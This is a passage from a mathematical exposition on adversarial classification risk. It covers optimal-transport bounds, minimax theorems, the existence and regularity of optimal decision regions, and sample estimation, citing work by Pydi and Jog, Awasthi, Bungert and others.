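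$$\mathbf{1}_{A^\epsilon}(x_0) + \mathbf{1}_{(A^c)^\epsilon}(x_1) \ge 1.$$

Integrating over $\pi$ shows that $R^\epsilon(A)$ is at least the total mass of $\pi$. The smallest risk is therefore at least the greatest mass of opposite labels that we can pair within a distance of $2\epsilon$.

Suppose now that both labels are equally likely, and let $p_0 = 2P_0$ and $p_1 = 2P_1$ be the class distributions with total mass 1. Let $D$ be the least mass that a coupling of $p_0$ and $p_1$ must pair at distance above $2\epsilon$. The pairing bound is then $(1-D)/2$, and the optimal-transport formula states that this bound is exact:

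$$\inf_A R^\epsilon(A) = \frac{1 - D}{2}.$$

Pydi and Jog first proved it for closed regions in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019). Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal found a similar result independently.

To show that some region comes close to the bound, the proof uses Strassen's theorem,

$$D = \sup_{C \text{ closed}} \big[p_1(C) - p_0(C^{2\epsilon})\big].$$

Inputs with label +1 in $C$ can find partners within $2\epsilon$ only in $C^{2\epsilon}$, so any excess of $p_1(C)$ over $p_0(C^{2\epsilon})$ must go to partners further away. Strassen's theorem adds that the largest such excess is the only obstacle. Given a closed set $C$, choose the region $A = C^\epsilon$. Its dilation is $C^{2\epsilon}$, and the whole ball around each point of $C$ lies in $A$. Hence

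$$R^\epsilon(A) \le \tfrac12\, p_0(C^{2\epsilon}) + \tfrac12\big[1 - p_1(C)\big],$$

and the right-hand side approaches $(1-D)/2$ as the excess for $C$ approaches $D$.

At $\epsilon = 0$, $D$ is the total variation distance between $p_0$ and $p_1$, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set, and the formula gives the smallest ordinary risk. At the other extreme, $D = 0$ exactly when $W_\infty(p_0, p_1) \le 2\epsilon$. The smallest adversarial risk is then 1/2, and a constant classifier achieves it.

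The argument relies on midpoints, which exist in $\mathbb{R}^d$ with any norm but not in every metric space. Pydi and Jog state the formula for all complete separable metric spaces, but it fails in some of them. One counterexample is a space with only two points, one for each label, at distance 1, with $\epsilon = 1/2$. The points are $2\epsilon$ apart, so $D = 0$ and the formula gives a smallest adversarial risk of 1/2. But each ball of radius $\epsilon$ contains only its centre, so a classifier that labels both points correctly has adversarial risk 0.

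### Four points and two bell curves

Let the labels be equally likely and $\epsilon = 0.5$. Points labeled −1 are at 0 or 3 with equal probability, and points labeled +1 are at 1 or 5 with equal probability. Only 0 and 1 are within $2\epsilon = 1$ of each other. We can pair the half of $p_0$ at 0 with the half of $p_1$ at 1, but the remaining halves, at 3 and 5, are too far apart, so $D = 1/2$ and the smallest risk is 1/4.

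Checking the balls directly gives the same value. To avoid every error, a classifier must assign −1 on [−0.5, 0.5] and [2.5, 3.5], and +1 on [0.5, 1.5] and [4.5, 5.5]. These requirements conflict only at the point 0.5, where either label causes an error on an input of mass 1/4. Assigning +1 exactly on $[0.5, 1.5] \cup [4.5, 5.5]$ causes an error only at the input 0, so the risk is 1/4.

| Radius | Mass paired within $2\epsilon$ | $D$ | Smallest risk |
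|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None | 1 | 0 |
| From 0.5 to just below 1 | 0 with 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1 or more | 0 with 1, and 3 with 5 | 0 | 1/2 |

For distributions with densities, one looks for a coupling and a region whose values match. Pydi does this for two equally likely normal distributions on the line with the same variance. With means −1 and 1 and standard deviation 1, the smallest ordinary risk is about 0.159. For $\epsilon = 0.5$, shifting $p_0$ to the right by $2\epsilon = 1$ centres it at 0, and its overlap with $p_1$ then has mass 0.617. The smallest adversarial risk is therefore at least half of this, 0.309, and the threshold at 0 attains this bound. For $\epsilon \geq 1$, the smallest adversarial risk is 1/2. At $\epsilon = 1.5$, the threshold at 0 has adversarial risk 0.69, which is worse than that of a constant classifier.

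Pydi also derives a simpler bound from the ordinary Wasserstein distances, $\tfrac12\big[1 - (W_p(p_0,p_1)/2\epsilon)^p\big]$, but says it is often too loose to be useful. In this example $W_p = 2$ for every $p$, so the bound is negative at $\epsilon = 0.5$.

When the labels aren't equally likely, some of the larger class has no partner. The smallest risk is still the greatest mass that we can pair within $2\epsilon$. Pydi and Jog write this with a ratio $T \ge 1$ between the probabilities of −1 and +1:

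$$\inf_A R^\epsilon(A) = \frac{1}{T+1}\Big[1 - \inf_{q \le T p_0} D(q, p_1)\Big],$$

where $q$ is a probability distribution chosen from the available mass of the larger class, and $D(q, p_1)$ is the least mass that a coupling of $q$ and $p_1$ pairs at distance above $2\epsilon$. If label −1 has probability 0.8 in the four-point example, then $T = 4$ and the input 1 has mass 0.1. It can pair with part of the mass at 0, while the input 5 still has no partner, so the smallest risk is 0.1. The best region now gives the point 0.5 the label −1 and sacrifices the input 1.

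Bungert and colleagues' version avoids unequal masses by coupling the data with a copy in which every label is swapped. They point out that for a finite dataset the transport problem is finite, although the original search runs over infinitely many regions.

### When the order of play does not matter

In adversarial risk, the classifier commits to a region first and the adversary responds. Suppose instead that the adversary first commits to shifted distributions $P_0'$ and $P_1'$, and the classifier then chooses the best region for them. The classifier has more information in this order, so its risk can't be higher. The minimax theorem states that it isn't lower either:

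$$\sup_{P_0',\,P_1'} \inf_A \big[P_0'(A) + P_1'(A^c)\big] = \inf_A \sup_{P_0',\,P_1'} \big[P_0'(A) + P_1'(A^c)\big],$$

with both suprema over distributions within $W_\infty$ distance $\epsilon$ of the originals. The smallest adversarial risk is thus the largest Bayes risk that the adversary can create by shifting the data.

The transport formula explains why. The adversary takes a best pairing within $2\epsilon$ and moves both members of each pair to their midpoint. The two labels then have equal mass at the midpoints, so every classifier misclassifies at least the mass of one member of each pair. Summed over the pairs, this mass equals the smallest adversarial risk. The attack doesn't depend on the classifier. In the four-point example with equal labels, it moves the inputs 0 and 1 to 0.5 and leaves 3 and 5 where they are.

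If the adversary is limited to deterministic attack maps instead of $W_\infty$ perturbations, it can matter whether the adversary or the classifier moves first. For example, suppose half of the inputs are at 0 with label −1, a quarter are at −1 and a quarter at 1, both with label +1, and $\epsilon = 0.5$. The smallest adversarial risk is 1/2. To achieve the same risk when moving first, the adversary has to split the mass at 0 between −0.5 and 0.5. A deterministic map can send that mass to only one of these points, where it can overlap with only one of the two quarters labeled +1, so the Bayes risk is at most 1/4.

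Pydi and Jog prove that the minimax theorem holds in $\mathbb{R}^d$ for any class probabilities and that a pure Nash equilibrium exists. In this equilibrium, which consists of one region and one pair of shifted distributions, neither player gains by changing its choice alone. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) proves a version of their theorem without assuming densities and shows that the best region can be Borel. In other complete separable spaces with midpoints, Pydi and Jog prove that the two orders give the same value, but they guarantee a worst pair of distributions only when the labels are equally likely, and they don't guarantee a best region.

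An equilibrium requires two conditions, which follow from the chain

$$R^\epsilon(A) \ge P_0^*(A) + P_1^*(A^c) \ge \inf_{A'}\big[P_0^*(A') + P_1^*(A'^c)\big].$$

The first inequality is an equality when $P_0^*$ and $P_1^*$ are a worst attack on $A$, and the second is one when $A$ is a Bayes classifier for the attacked data. Frank derives such conditions, known as complementary slackness, and uses them to analyse best regions.

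Training once on worst-case data doesn't guarantee a robust classifier, because a Bayes classifier for the attacked data can still have a higher adversarial risk on the original data. In the four-point example, the attacked inputs lie at 0.5, 3 and 5, and the region $A = \{5\}$ has the smallest possible risk on them, 1/4. Its adversarial risk on the original data is 1/2, because the adversary can also move the input 5 slightly to either side, out of $A$.

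The theorem also requires that the classifier be free to use any decision region. Suppose every input equals 0 with label +1, $\epsilon = 1$, and only two classifiers are available, one that errs only at −1 and one that errs only at 1. If the classifier is chosen first, the risk is 1. If the adversary commits first, its best strategy is to split the inputs evenly between the two points, which gives risk 1/2. Choosing between the two classifiers at random also gives risk 1/2. Pydi and Jog mention a 2021 proof that equilibria exist for randomised classifiers with parameters, but neither that proof nor the theorem implies that a single neural network of fixed size has an equilibrium.

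### More than two classes

With $K$ classes, the adversary turns the class measures $\mu_i$ into measures $\nu_i$. The best classifier then picks the class with the most mass at each point. The mass it classifies correctly is the total mass of $\lambda$, the smallest measure that is at least as large as every $\nu_i$. The smallest risk is therefore 1 minus the least total mass of $\lambda$ that the adversary can achieve. García Trillos and colleagues introduced this formulation as a generalised barycentre problem, and Kim and Kwon (2026) review it in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*.

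An equivalent form replaces pairs by groups. The adversary assembles inputs from a set $S$ of different classes that can all reach a common point. The classifier can be right about only one of them there, so the smallest risk is

$$\max \sum_{S} (|S| - 1)\,|\pi_S|,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of classes in the group and $|\pi_S|$ is the mass that each of them contributes. With two classes, this is again the greatest mass of pairs.

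The formula assumes classifiers that may output probabilities. In the binary case a classifier with fixed labels does equally well, but with three classes it may not. Suppose three equally likely classes are each concentrated at one corner of an equilateral triangle with side $1.9\epsilon$ in the Euclidean plane. The balls of radius $\epsilon$ around any two corners overlap, but no point lies in all three. A classifier that gives each of the two classes probability 1/2 wherever their balls overlap has risk 1/2. A classifier with fixed labels can be correct throughout the ball of at most one class, because any two balls share points and each point gets only one label, so its risk is at least 2/3.

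### Estimating the smallest risk from a sample

The natural estimate of the smallest adversarial risk is the smallest adversarial error on $n$ random examples. On average it is too low, because the minimum adapts to the sample, but it still gives a lower bound. By Hoeffding's inequality, a region that is nearly best for the true distribution has a sample error at most slightly above its true risk, and the smallest sample error can't exceed that region's sample error. So with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the true smallest risk is at least the estimate minus $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. In high dimensions the bound may be useless, since the sample may contain no two examples with opposite labels within $2\epsilon$ of each other, which makes the estimate 0.

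A full confidence interval requires the distribution of the estimate. In the four-point example at $\epsilon = 0.5$ with equal labels, the estimate is the smaller of the observed frequencies of the inputs 0 and 1. For $n = 100$ it averages about 0.222, below the true value of 0.25. Its error, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, converges in distribution to the minimum of two correlated normal variables, which isn't normal.

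Tiny changes in the data can also make the smallest risk jump. If the input 1 moves to 1.001, it no longer pairs with 0, and the smallest risk drops from 1/4 to 0. Kim and Kwon give an example with three classes in which an arbitrarily small move lowers it from 2/3 to 1/3. For this reason, their central limit theorems don't cover an adversary with a hard limit of $\epsilon$ on each move. Kim and Kwon instead subtract a cost $c(x, x')$ for each move from the expected loss. They assume that the cost is a continuous, symmetric and strictly convex function of $x - x'$, that it eventually grows faster than distance, and that it meets a technical condition on its shape. An example is $(\|x - x'\|/\epsilon)^p$ with $p > 1$ and the Euclidean norm.

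This changes the quantity being estimated. Under that cost, the new value is never above the original smallest risk, because a move longer than $\epsilon$ has a cost greater than the error it can cause, and shorter moves also have a positive cost. Moving two inputs at distance $r$ to their midpoint has a total cost of $2(r/2\epsilon)^p$ and a gain of 1. With $p = 2$, only pairs closer than about $1.41\epsilon$ are worth attacking, compared with $2\epsilon$ under the hard limit. In the four-point example, the value at $\epsilon = 0.5$ is 0 instead of 1/4.

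For this modified value, write $\widehat R_n$ for the estimate from $n$ independent examples. Kim and Kwon prove that

$$\sqrt n\,\big(\widehat R_n - \mathbb{E}\widehat R_n\big) \to N(0, \sigma^2)$$

in distribution, provided that the transport problem's dual has a unique solution. The variance $\sigma^2$ is that of the best classifier's loss on a random example, after subtracting the adversary's cost. With two classes, they prove uniqueness when both have densities and connected supports and the best attack leaves some mass unpaired. The theorem centres the estimate at its own mean, so it doesn't correct the downward bias.

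Their second theorem centres the estimate at a population value, but only after adding the same random noise to the sample and to the true distribution. It assumes uniqueness for the noisy problem, sufficiently smooth noise, class supports with negligible boundaries, and an input distribution with light enough tails. The resulting interval is for the smallest risk on noisy data.

Kim and Kwon also bound how much the risk of a classifier that is optimal for the sample can exceed that of the best classifier, again under the modified cost. If the inputs have a finite third moment, the expected excess risk is at most a constant times $n^{-1/2}$ in one dimension, $n^{-1/2}\sqrt{\log(1+n)}$ in two, and $n^{-1/d}$ in $d \ge 3$ dimensions. Halving the bound in ten dimensions takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as many examples. For bounded data concentrated near a set of lower dimension, they prove a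 faster rate that depends on that dimension instead of $d$.

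## Showing that a best region exists, and improving a given one

The transport formula gives the infimum of the adversarial risk, but this doesn't guarantee that any region attains it. Giving each point its more likely label minimises the ordinary risk, but it can produce a region with high adversarial risk.

For example, let the inputs be uniform on [0, 4] with $\epsilon = 0.25$. Let the true label be +1 on [0.9, 1.1] and from 2 upward, and −1 elsewhere. The Bayes region $[0.9, 1.1] \cup [2, \infty)$ has ordinary risk 0. Under attack, the classifier misclassifies inputs labelled −1 on [0.65, 0.9), (1.1, 1.35] and [1.75, 2), a length of 0.75. It misclassifies inputs labelled +1 on [0.9, 1.1] and [2, 2.25), a length of 0.45. The adversarial risk is therefore 1.2/4 = 0.30.

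Labelling the short interval +1 gains nothing, because it is only 0.2 wide and the adversary can push every input out of it. The adversary can also push nearby inputs on both sides into it, where they are misclassified. The region $[2, \infty)$ leaves the interval out. Its ordinary risk is 0.05, but its adversarial risk is only 0.175. By the pairing bound, no region has a lower adversarial risk. Pairing each input in [1.5, 2) with the one 0.5 to its right, and the inputs in [0.9, 1.1] with those in [0.6, 0.8], gives a paired mass of 0.7/4 = 0.175.

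### Minimising by taking limits

Here we could guess the best region and check it. To prove that one exists in general, Awasthi and colleagues use the direct method of the calculus of variations, which has three steps:

1. Take a minimising sequence, meaning regions $A_n$ whose risks tend to the infimum.
2. Find a subsequence that converges to some region $A$.
3. Show that the risk is lower semicontinuous, so that the risk of $A$ is at most the limit of the risks of the $A_n$.

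They illustrate the second step with functions of one number. For $(x^2-1)^2$, every term of the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1, … is a minimiser. The sequence does not converge, but its odd-numbered terms do, because they all equal 1. For $1/x^2$, the values along 1, 2, 3, … tend to the infimum 0, but the sequence itself tends to infinity and no minimiser exists.

The third step is easy for adversarial risk. Suppose each point has the same label under $A$ as under $A_n$ once $n$ is large enough. If the ball around $x$ contains a point $a$ of $A$, then $a$ is in $A_n$ for all large $n$, so the ball meets those $A_n$ too. By Fatou's lemma, the mass of the points lying in all but finitely many of a sequence of sets is at most the lower limit of the sets' masses, so $P_0(A^\epsilon) \le \liminf P_0(A_n^\epsilon)$. The same argument applies to the complements and $P_1$, so $R^\epsilon(A) \le \liminf R^\epsilon(A_n)$.

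The inequality can be strict. In the example, the regions $[2, \infty) \cup (1, 1 + \tfrac1n)$ converge to $[2, \infty)$. Their risks tend to 0.25, while the limit has risk 0.175.

The second step is harder, because a sequence of regions may have no convergent subsequence. For example, let $A_n$ contain the numbers in [0, 1] whose $n$-th binary digit is 1. These regions are stripes that get finer as $n$ grows, and along any subsequence the label of almost every point in [0, 1] keeps switching. The two published proofs below handle this problem differently.

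### Closed balls and limits of sets

Awasthi and colleagues use the fact that the dilations can converge even when the regions do not. When the stripes of $A_n$ are much narrower than $\epsilon$, its dilation is almost exactly the interval from $-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$.

The set $\limsup A_n$ consists of the points that lie in infinitely many $A_n$, and $\liminf A_n$ consists of those that lie in all but finitely many. By the key lemma, every sequence of regions in $\mathbb{R}^d$ has a subsequence for which $\limsup A_n^\epsilon$ and $\liminf A_n^\epsilon$ differ only by a set of zero volume.

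The proof starts from a theorem of Rockafellar and Wets, which provides a subsequence and a closed set $K$ such that every point of $K$ is a limit of points $a_n \in A_n$, and every limit of points taken from infinitely many of the $A_n$ lies in $K$. For the stripes, $K$ is the whole interval [0, 1]. The proof then compares the distance from $x$ to $K$ with $\epsilon$.

- If the distance is less than $\epsilon$, then $x$ is within $\epsilon$ of some point of $K$, hence of $a_n$ for all large $n$, and so $x$ lies in $\liminf A_n^\epsilon$.
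- If $x$ lies in $\limsup A_n^\epsilon$, then infinitely many $A_n$ have a point within $\epsilon$ of $x$. Some of these points converge to a point of $K$, so the distance is at most $\epsilon$.

The two limits can therefore differ only at distance exactly $\epsilon$ from $K$, and the lemma on porous sets shows that these points have zero volume. (Awasthi and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a longer route, through the boundary of $\liminf A_n^\epsilon$.)

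Suppose now that $P_0$ has a density, and let $A = \limsup A_n$ for this subsequence of a minimising sequence. If a ball contains a point that lies in infinitely many $A_n$, it meets infinitely many $A_n$. Hence

$$P_0(A^\epsilon) \le P_0(\limsup A_n^\epsilon) = P_0(\liminf A_n^\epsilon) \le \liminf P_0(A_n^\epsilon).$$

The equality uses the lemma and the density. For the other class, $A^c = \liminf A_n^c$, and

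$$P_1((A^c)^\epsilon) \le P_1(\liminf (A_n^c)^\epsilon) \le \liminf P_1((A_n^c)^\epsilon),$$

with no assumption on $P_1$. Adding the two lines shows that $A$ has the smallest possible risk. If only $P_1$ has a density, we can swap the labels.

The theorem covers closed balls of any norm on $\mathbb{R}^d$ and requires that at least one class have a density. It is stated for universally measurable regions, and the claim that their dilations stay measurable has the gap described earlier. This proof avoids the gap if the $A_n$ are Borel, because then $A$ is Borel too.

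The lemma itself can fail without a density. It fails in the earlier example with the inputs labelled −1 uniform on a horizontal segment, if the stripes are at height $\epsilon$ above it. The adversary can reach the stripes only by moving an input straight up, so the dilations cut the segment into the same stripes, and no subsequence converges.

### Open balls and averaged regions

Bungert and colleagues work with open balls and treat regions as equal when they differ only on a null set of a reference measure $\nu$. They replace the supremum in the loss with the essential supremum and use the three conditions on $\nu$ stated earlier.

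Their notion of convergence is weaker. They use weak-star compactness, which guarantees that every sequence of regions has a subsequence and a function $u$ with values between 0 and 1 such that

$$\nu(A_n \cap S) \to \int_S u\,d\nu$$

for every set $S$ of finite $\nu$-measure. For the stripes, with length as $\nu$, the limit is $u = 1/2$ on [0, 1], since each fine stripe pattern fills half of any interval. The limit always exists, but it may be a function instead of a region.

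The risk therefore has to make sense for functions. With $U_\epsilon(x)$ for the open ball, define

$$J(u) = \int \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{U_\epsilon(x)} u \; dP_0(x) + \int \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{U_\epsilon(x)} (1-u)\; dP_1(x).$$

For the indicator of a region, this is the essential adversarial risk. $J$ is the objective of the convex relaxation described earlier, which replaces the perimeter with a nonlocal total variation.

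$J$ is also lower semicontinuous. If $u$ is positive on a part $S$ of the ball around $x$ with $\nu(S) > 0$, then $\nu(A_n \cap S)$ tends to a positive number, so an input at $x$ with label −1 counts as an error for $A_n$ once $n$ is large enough. The same holds for $1-u$ and label +1, and Fatou's lemma gives $J(u) \le m$, where $m$ is the smallest risk.

Cutting $u$ at a level $t$ gives back a region, $\{u \ge t\}$. The average of these regions' essential risks over $t$ from 0 to 1 is $J(u)$. None of these risks is below $m$, and their average is at most $m$, so almost all of them equal $m$. For example, for the two point masses at −1 and +1 with $\epsilon = 1.5$, the constant function $u = 1/2$ has $J(u) = 1/2$. Its level sets are the whole line for $t \le 1/2$ and the empty set for $t > 1/2$, and both give constant classifiers with the smallest risk, 1/2.

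The last step is the repair from the section on open and closed balls, which makes the ordinary supremum agree with the essential one.

This proof works in separable metric spaces that carry a suitable $\nu$, and it covers training sets as well as densities. Bungert and colleagues use their doubling condition for both semicontinuity and the repair, but the arguments here and in the earlier section do not need it. In $\mathbb{R}^d$, the earlier choice $\nu = P + \gamma$ therefore works for every data distribution, so a best region for open balls always exists.

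### Removing the density assumption

For closed balls, the minimax theorem in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* implies that a Borel region of smallest risk exists, without assuming a density.

| Existence result | Balls | Input space | Condition on the data | Best region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awasthi and colleagues, extended version | Closed | $\mathbb{R}^d$, any norm | $P_0$ or $P_1$ has a density | Universally measurable |
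| Bungert and colleagues | Open | Separable metric spaces | A suitable reference measure exists | Borel |
| *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* | Closed | $\mathbb{R}^d$, any norm | None | Borel |

Submodularity gives a short direct proof of the same fact. Let $e(A) = R^\epsilon(A) - m$ be the excess of a region over the smallest risk. Since $A \cap D$ has risk at least $m$, submodularity implies

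$$e(A \cup D) \le e(A) + e(D).$$

Let $A_n$ be Borel regions with $e(A_n) \le 2^{-n}$. The union of $A_N, \dots, A_M$ then has excess at most $2^{1-N}$, however large $M$ is. As $M$ grows, these unions increase to $U_N$, the union of all $A_n$ with $n \ge N$. Dilation commutes with unions, so the $P_0$ terms of the finite unions converge to the $P_0$ term of $U_N$. The complements shrink, so the $P_1$ term of $U_N$ is no larger than that of any of these finite unions. Hence $e(U_N) \le 2^{1-N}$.

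As $N$ grows, the $U_N$ decrease to $\limsup A_n$. The same argument with the two classes exchanged shows that this limit has excess at most $2^{1-N}$ for every $N$, so its excess is 0.

The only fact about balls that the proof uses is that the set of inputs the adversary can move into a Borel region is measurable. Awasthi and colleagues prove that a best region exists when the adversary swaps letters at specified positions in a text, but leave the question open for small rotations and for multiplying each coordinate by a factor near 1. For both the rotations and the rescalings, the permitted pairs $(x, x')$ form a closed set, so the proof also gives a best Borel region.

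### More than two classes

Submodularity concerns unions and intersections of a single region, so this proof doesn't carry over directly to $K$ classes. For open balls in $\mathbb{R}^d$, a geometric argument can replace it. Let $S_i$ be the set of inputs whose open $\epsilon$-ball lies entirely in $A_i$. The risk is $1 - \sum_i \mu_i(S_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the class measure of class $i$. The sets $S_i$ are closed, and points of different $S_i$ are at least $2\epsilon$ apart. Conversely, any closed sets with this separation come from a classifier, because their open $\epsilon$-dilations don't overlap.

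Some sequence of classifiers has risks that tend to the infimum, and it has a subsequence along which each $S_i$ converges in the sense of Rockafellar and Wets. The limit sets are also at least $2\epsilon$ apart. An input that lies in infinitely many of the sets for class $i$ also lies in their limit set, so the mass of the limit set is at least the limit superior of their masses. A best classifier with fixed labels therefore exists for every data distribution. If all classes have densities, the closed-ball risk equals the open-ball risk, so the result also holds for closed balls.

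*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* credits García Trillos and colleagues with extending some of the existence and minimax results for binary classification to many classes. If classifiers may output probabilities, weak-star compactness is convenient because the limit is itself a permitted classifier and doesn't have to be converted into decision regions.

The repair for open balls also extends. At each point $z$, it assigns class $i$ the supremum of the essential infima of $f_i$ over the balls that contain $z$ and are centered at data points. These values sum to at most 1 across the classes, because finitely many open balls that share a point also share a set of positive $\nu$-measure. Any remainder can be added to the first class's value.

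### Opening and closing a region

The existence proofs don't tell us how to find a best region, but there are two operations that improve a given one or at least leave its risk unchanged. The opening of $A$ is

$$B = (A^{-\epsilon})^\epsilon,$$

the union of all closed $\epsilon$-balls that lie inside $A$. Two facts show that $R^\epsilon(B) \le R^\epsilon(A)$.

- Since $B \subset A$, also $B^\epsilon \subset A^\epsilon$. No input labelled −1 becomes vulnerable.
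- The erosions of $A$ and $B$ are equal. If the ball around $x$ lies in $A$, it is one of the balls that make up $B$. So every input labelled +1 that was safe stays safe.

The risk falls by exactly $P_0(A^\epsilon \setminus B^\epsilon)$. In the example at the start of this section, the erosion of the Bayes region is $[2.25, \infty)$, because no ball of radius 0.25 fits into [0.9, 1.1]. Dilating it gives $[2, \infty)$. Inputs in [0.65, 1.35] can no longer reach the positive region. Those labelled −1 have mass 0.5/4 = 0.125, so the risk drops from 0.30 to 0.175.

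The closing of $A$ is $E = (A^\epsilon)^{-\epsilon}$. It equals the complement of the opening of $A^c$, so the same proof with the labels swapped gives $R^\epsilon(E) \le R^\epsilon(A)$. Closing fills gaps too thin to hold a ball. In the example, closing changes nothing because the gap from 1.1 to 2 is 0.9 wide and a ball is 0.5 wide.

Neither operation always minimizes the risk. Opening removes an isolated interval only if it is narrower than $2\epsilon$, but in the earlier example with a single interval of positive labels, removing the interval lowers the risk whenever it is narrower than $4\epsilon$. The interval there had width 0.6, so opening keeps it and the risk stays at 0.25 instead of falling to 0.15.

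Any Borel region $D$ between the opening and the closing of $A$ also has risk at most $R^\epsilon(A)$, because its dilation lies inside the closing's dilation, $A^\epsilon$, and its erosion contains the opening's erosion, $A^{-\epsilon}$. Bungert and colleagues state this result for best regions. In their proof, they claim that the opening and the closing have the same erosion, which can be false, but the two inclusions above are enough to prove the result.

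If $A$ is closed, closed balls cause no measurability problem for openings. When $P_0$ has a density, we can always start from a closed best region, because replacing $A$ by its closure adds only a set of zero volume to $A^\epsilon$ and makes $A^c$ smaller. When $P_1$ has a density, we can use the interior of $A$ in the same way.

Opening takes a lot of computation for a neural network. To decide whether an input $x$ belongs to the opened region, we have to find a centre within $\epsilon$ of $x$ whose whole $\epsilon$-ball is positive. Each candidate centre needs a certificate that its ball is positive, which is already hard to compute for $x$ itself.

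### Regions made of balls

Awasthi and colleagues call a classifier pseudo-certifiably robust at a point $x$ of $A$ if some closed $\epsilon$-ball in $A$ contains $x$. The region $A$ has the property if this holds at every point of $A$, which means that $A$ equals its own opening.

Certifiable robustness is stronger, because it requires the ball centred at $x$ to lie in one region. Take $A = [2, \infty)$ with $\epsilon = 0.25$. At 2.1 the classifier is pseudo-certifiably robust, because the ball $[2, 2.5]$ contains 2.1 and lies in $A$. It is not certifiably robust there, since an adversary can still move the input to 1.9. Pseudo-certifiable robustness rules out parts of a region that are too thin to hold a ball, but it does not guarantee that a given input is protected.

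By the corrected theorem, if a class has a density, then one best region is pseudo-certifiably robust and another has a pseudo-certifiably robust complement. We get them by opening and closing a best region, respectively.

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri originally claimed a stronger theorem in their 2021 conference paper, *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, namely that a single best region has the property at the points of both $A$ and $A^c$. The extended version credits Ryan Murray with finding the error.

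An example adapted from Bungert and colleagues shows that the claim is false. Let the balls be Euclidean balls in the plane with radius $\epsilon = 1$. The inputs labelled +1 are at (1.1, 1.1) and (−1.1, −1.1), and those labelled −1 are at (1.1, −1.1) and (−1.1, 1.1), all equally likely. The closed balls around these four points are disjoint, so the smallest risk is 0, and every best region contains the two balls around the +1 inputs and does not intersect the other two.

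Suppose the origin belongs to $A$. A unit ball that contains the origin has a centre $y$ of length at most 1. The two negative inputs are opposite vectors, so one of them, $c$, satisfies $y \cdot c \ge 0$. Then

$$\|y - c\|^2 \le \|y\|^2 + \|c\|^2 \le 1 + 2.42 < 4,$$

so the ball around $y$ overlaps the one around $c$, which lies in $A^c$. No unit ball containing the origin therefore fits into $A$. If the origin belongs to $A^c$, the same argument applies with the positive inputs. Replacing the four points by tiny discs gives a counterexample with densities.

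The second correction restricts the distributions. The 2021 theorem covered every distribution, for norms whose unit ball is strictly convex or a polytope. The extended version allows every norm but assumes that $P_0$ or $P_1$ has a density. According to its acknowledgements, Laurent Meunier pointed out a missing step in the earlier proof. A remark after the corrected theorem still claims a best region "for any distribution", though the theorem no longer covers every distribution. The later result for closed balls shows that the claim is true as far as existence goes.

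### The largest and the smallest best region

Since the union of two best regions is again a best region, we can look for the largest. Bungert and colleagues take a finite reference measure $\nu$ and a sequence of best regions whose $\nu$-measures approach the highest possible value. The union of these regions is still a best region, and its measure equals that value. Every other best region lies inside it up to a $\nu$-null set, because otherwise adding that region would raise the measure. Intersections give a smallest best region in the same way.

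In the example with the short interval, an attack can reach only points between −0.25 and 4.25. Within that range, the largest best region is $[1.75, 4.25]$ and the smallest is $[2.25, 4.25]$, up to null sets. Every threshold between 1.75 and 2.25 has the same risk of 0.175.

Closing the largest region and opening the smallest changes them only on null sets and makes their boundaries more regular. The smallest region becomes inner regular, meaning that for every boundary point $x$, the region contains an open $\epsilon$-ball whose centre is exactly $\epsilon$ from $x$. The largest region becomes outer regular, meaning that each of its boundary points has such a ball in the complement.

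One-sided regularity still allows sharp features. Suppose two inputs labelled +1 are exactly $2\epsilon$ apart in the plane, and the smallest best region consists of the two open discs of radius $\epsilon$ around them. This region is inner regular, but the discs touch at one point, and near that point the boundary is two curves instead of the graph of one function.

### A best region with a smooth boundary

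Opening and then closing such a region does not always smooth it from both sides, as Bungert and colleagues show with the two discs. Closing fills the two narrow wedges beside the touching point with curved triangles. The result is outer regular, but no disc of radius $\epsilon$ inside it reaches the outer edges of the triangles. Opening removes the triangles again, so alternating the two operations never makes this region regular on both sides.

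Sometimes no best region is regular on both sides at radius $\epsilon$. In the original version of the example with four inputs, which has open balls and inputs at $(\pm\epsilon, \pm\epsilon)$, a best region can be regular on both sides only up to radius $(\sqrt2 - 1)\epsilon$, or about $0.41\epsilon$.

Their main regularity theorem nevertheless guarantees that, for open Euclidean balls in $\mathbb{R}^d$, some best region has a boundary that is locally the graph of a $C^{1,1/3}$ function. Such a function is differentiable, and its gradient differs between two nearby points by at most a constant times the cube root of their distance. Without an adversary, there may be no smooth solution, because the boundary of a Bayes classifier can be arbitrarily ragged.

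The proof uses the freedom between the opening and the closing of a best region. Every region between them is also best, so we may draw the boundary anywhere in the gap. For the two discs, this means drawing a smooth neck through the triangles. Bungert and colleagues use smoothed versions $d_1$ and $d_2$ of the distances to the opening and to the complement of the closing, and set

$$B = \{x : d_1(x) \le \kappa\, d_2(x)\}.$$

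By Sard's theorem, $\kappa$ can be chosen between 1/2 and 2 so that the boundary of $B$ is smooth inside the gap. Where the opening and the closing share a boundary, balls of radius $\epsilon$ touch it from both sides. By a theorem of Lewicka and Peres, the boundary there is $C^{1,1}$, meaning that it is locally the graph of a function whose gradient changes at most in proportion to distance.

The exponent 1/3 comes from the places where the width of the gap shrinks to zero. For two boundary points at distance $r$, the proof compares the width of the gap with $r^\alpha$. If the gap is wider, the gradients differ by at most a multiple of $r^{1-\alpha}$. If it is narrower, they differ by at most a multiple of $r^{\alpha/2}$ for small $r$. The two exponents are equal at $\alpha = 2/3$, where both are 1/3.

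Bungert and colleagues don't claim that 1/3 is the best exponent. They expect nothing better than $C^{1,1}$ in general and leave open whether a best region with that regularity always exists. The regularity also depends on using the Euclidean norm, because an $\ell_\infty$ ball is a cube, and a region made of such balls can have corners however often we open it.

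## Finding the boundary of a best region, and when it is unique

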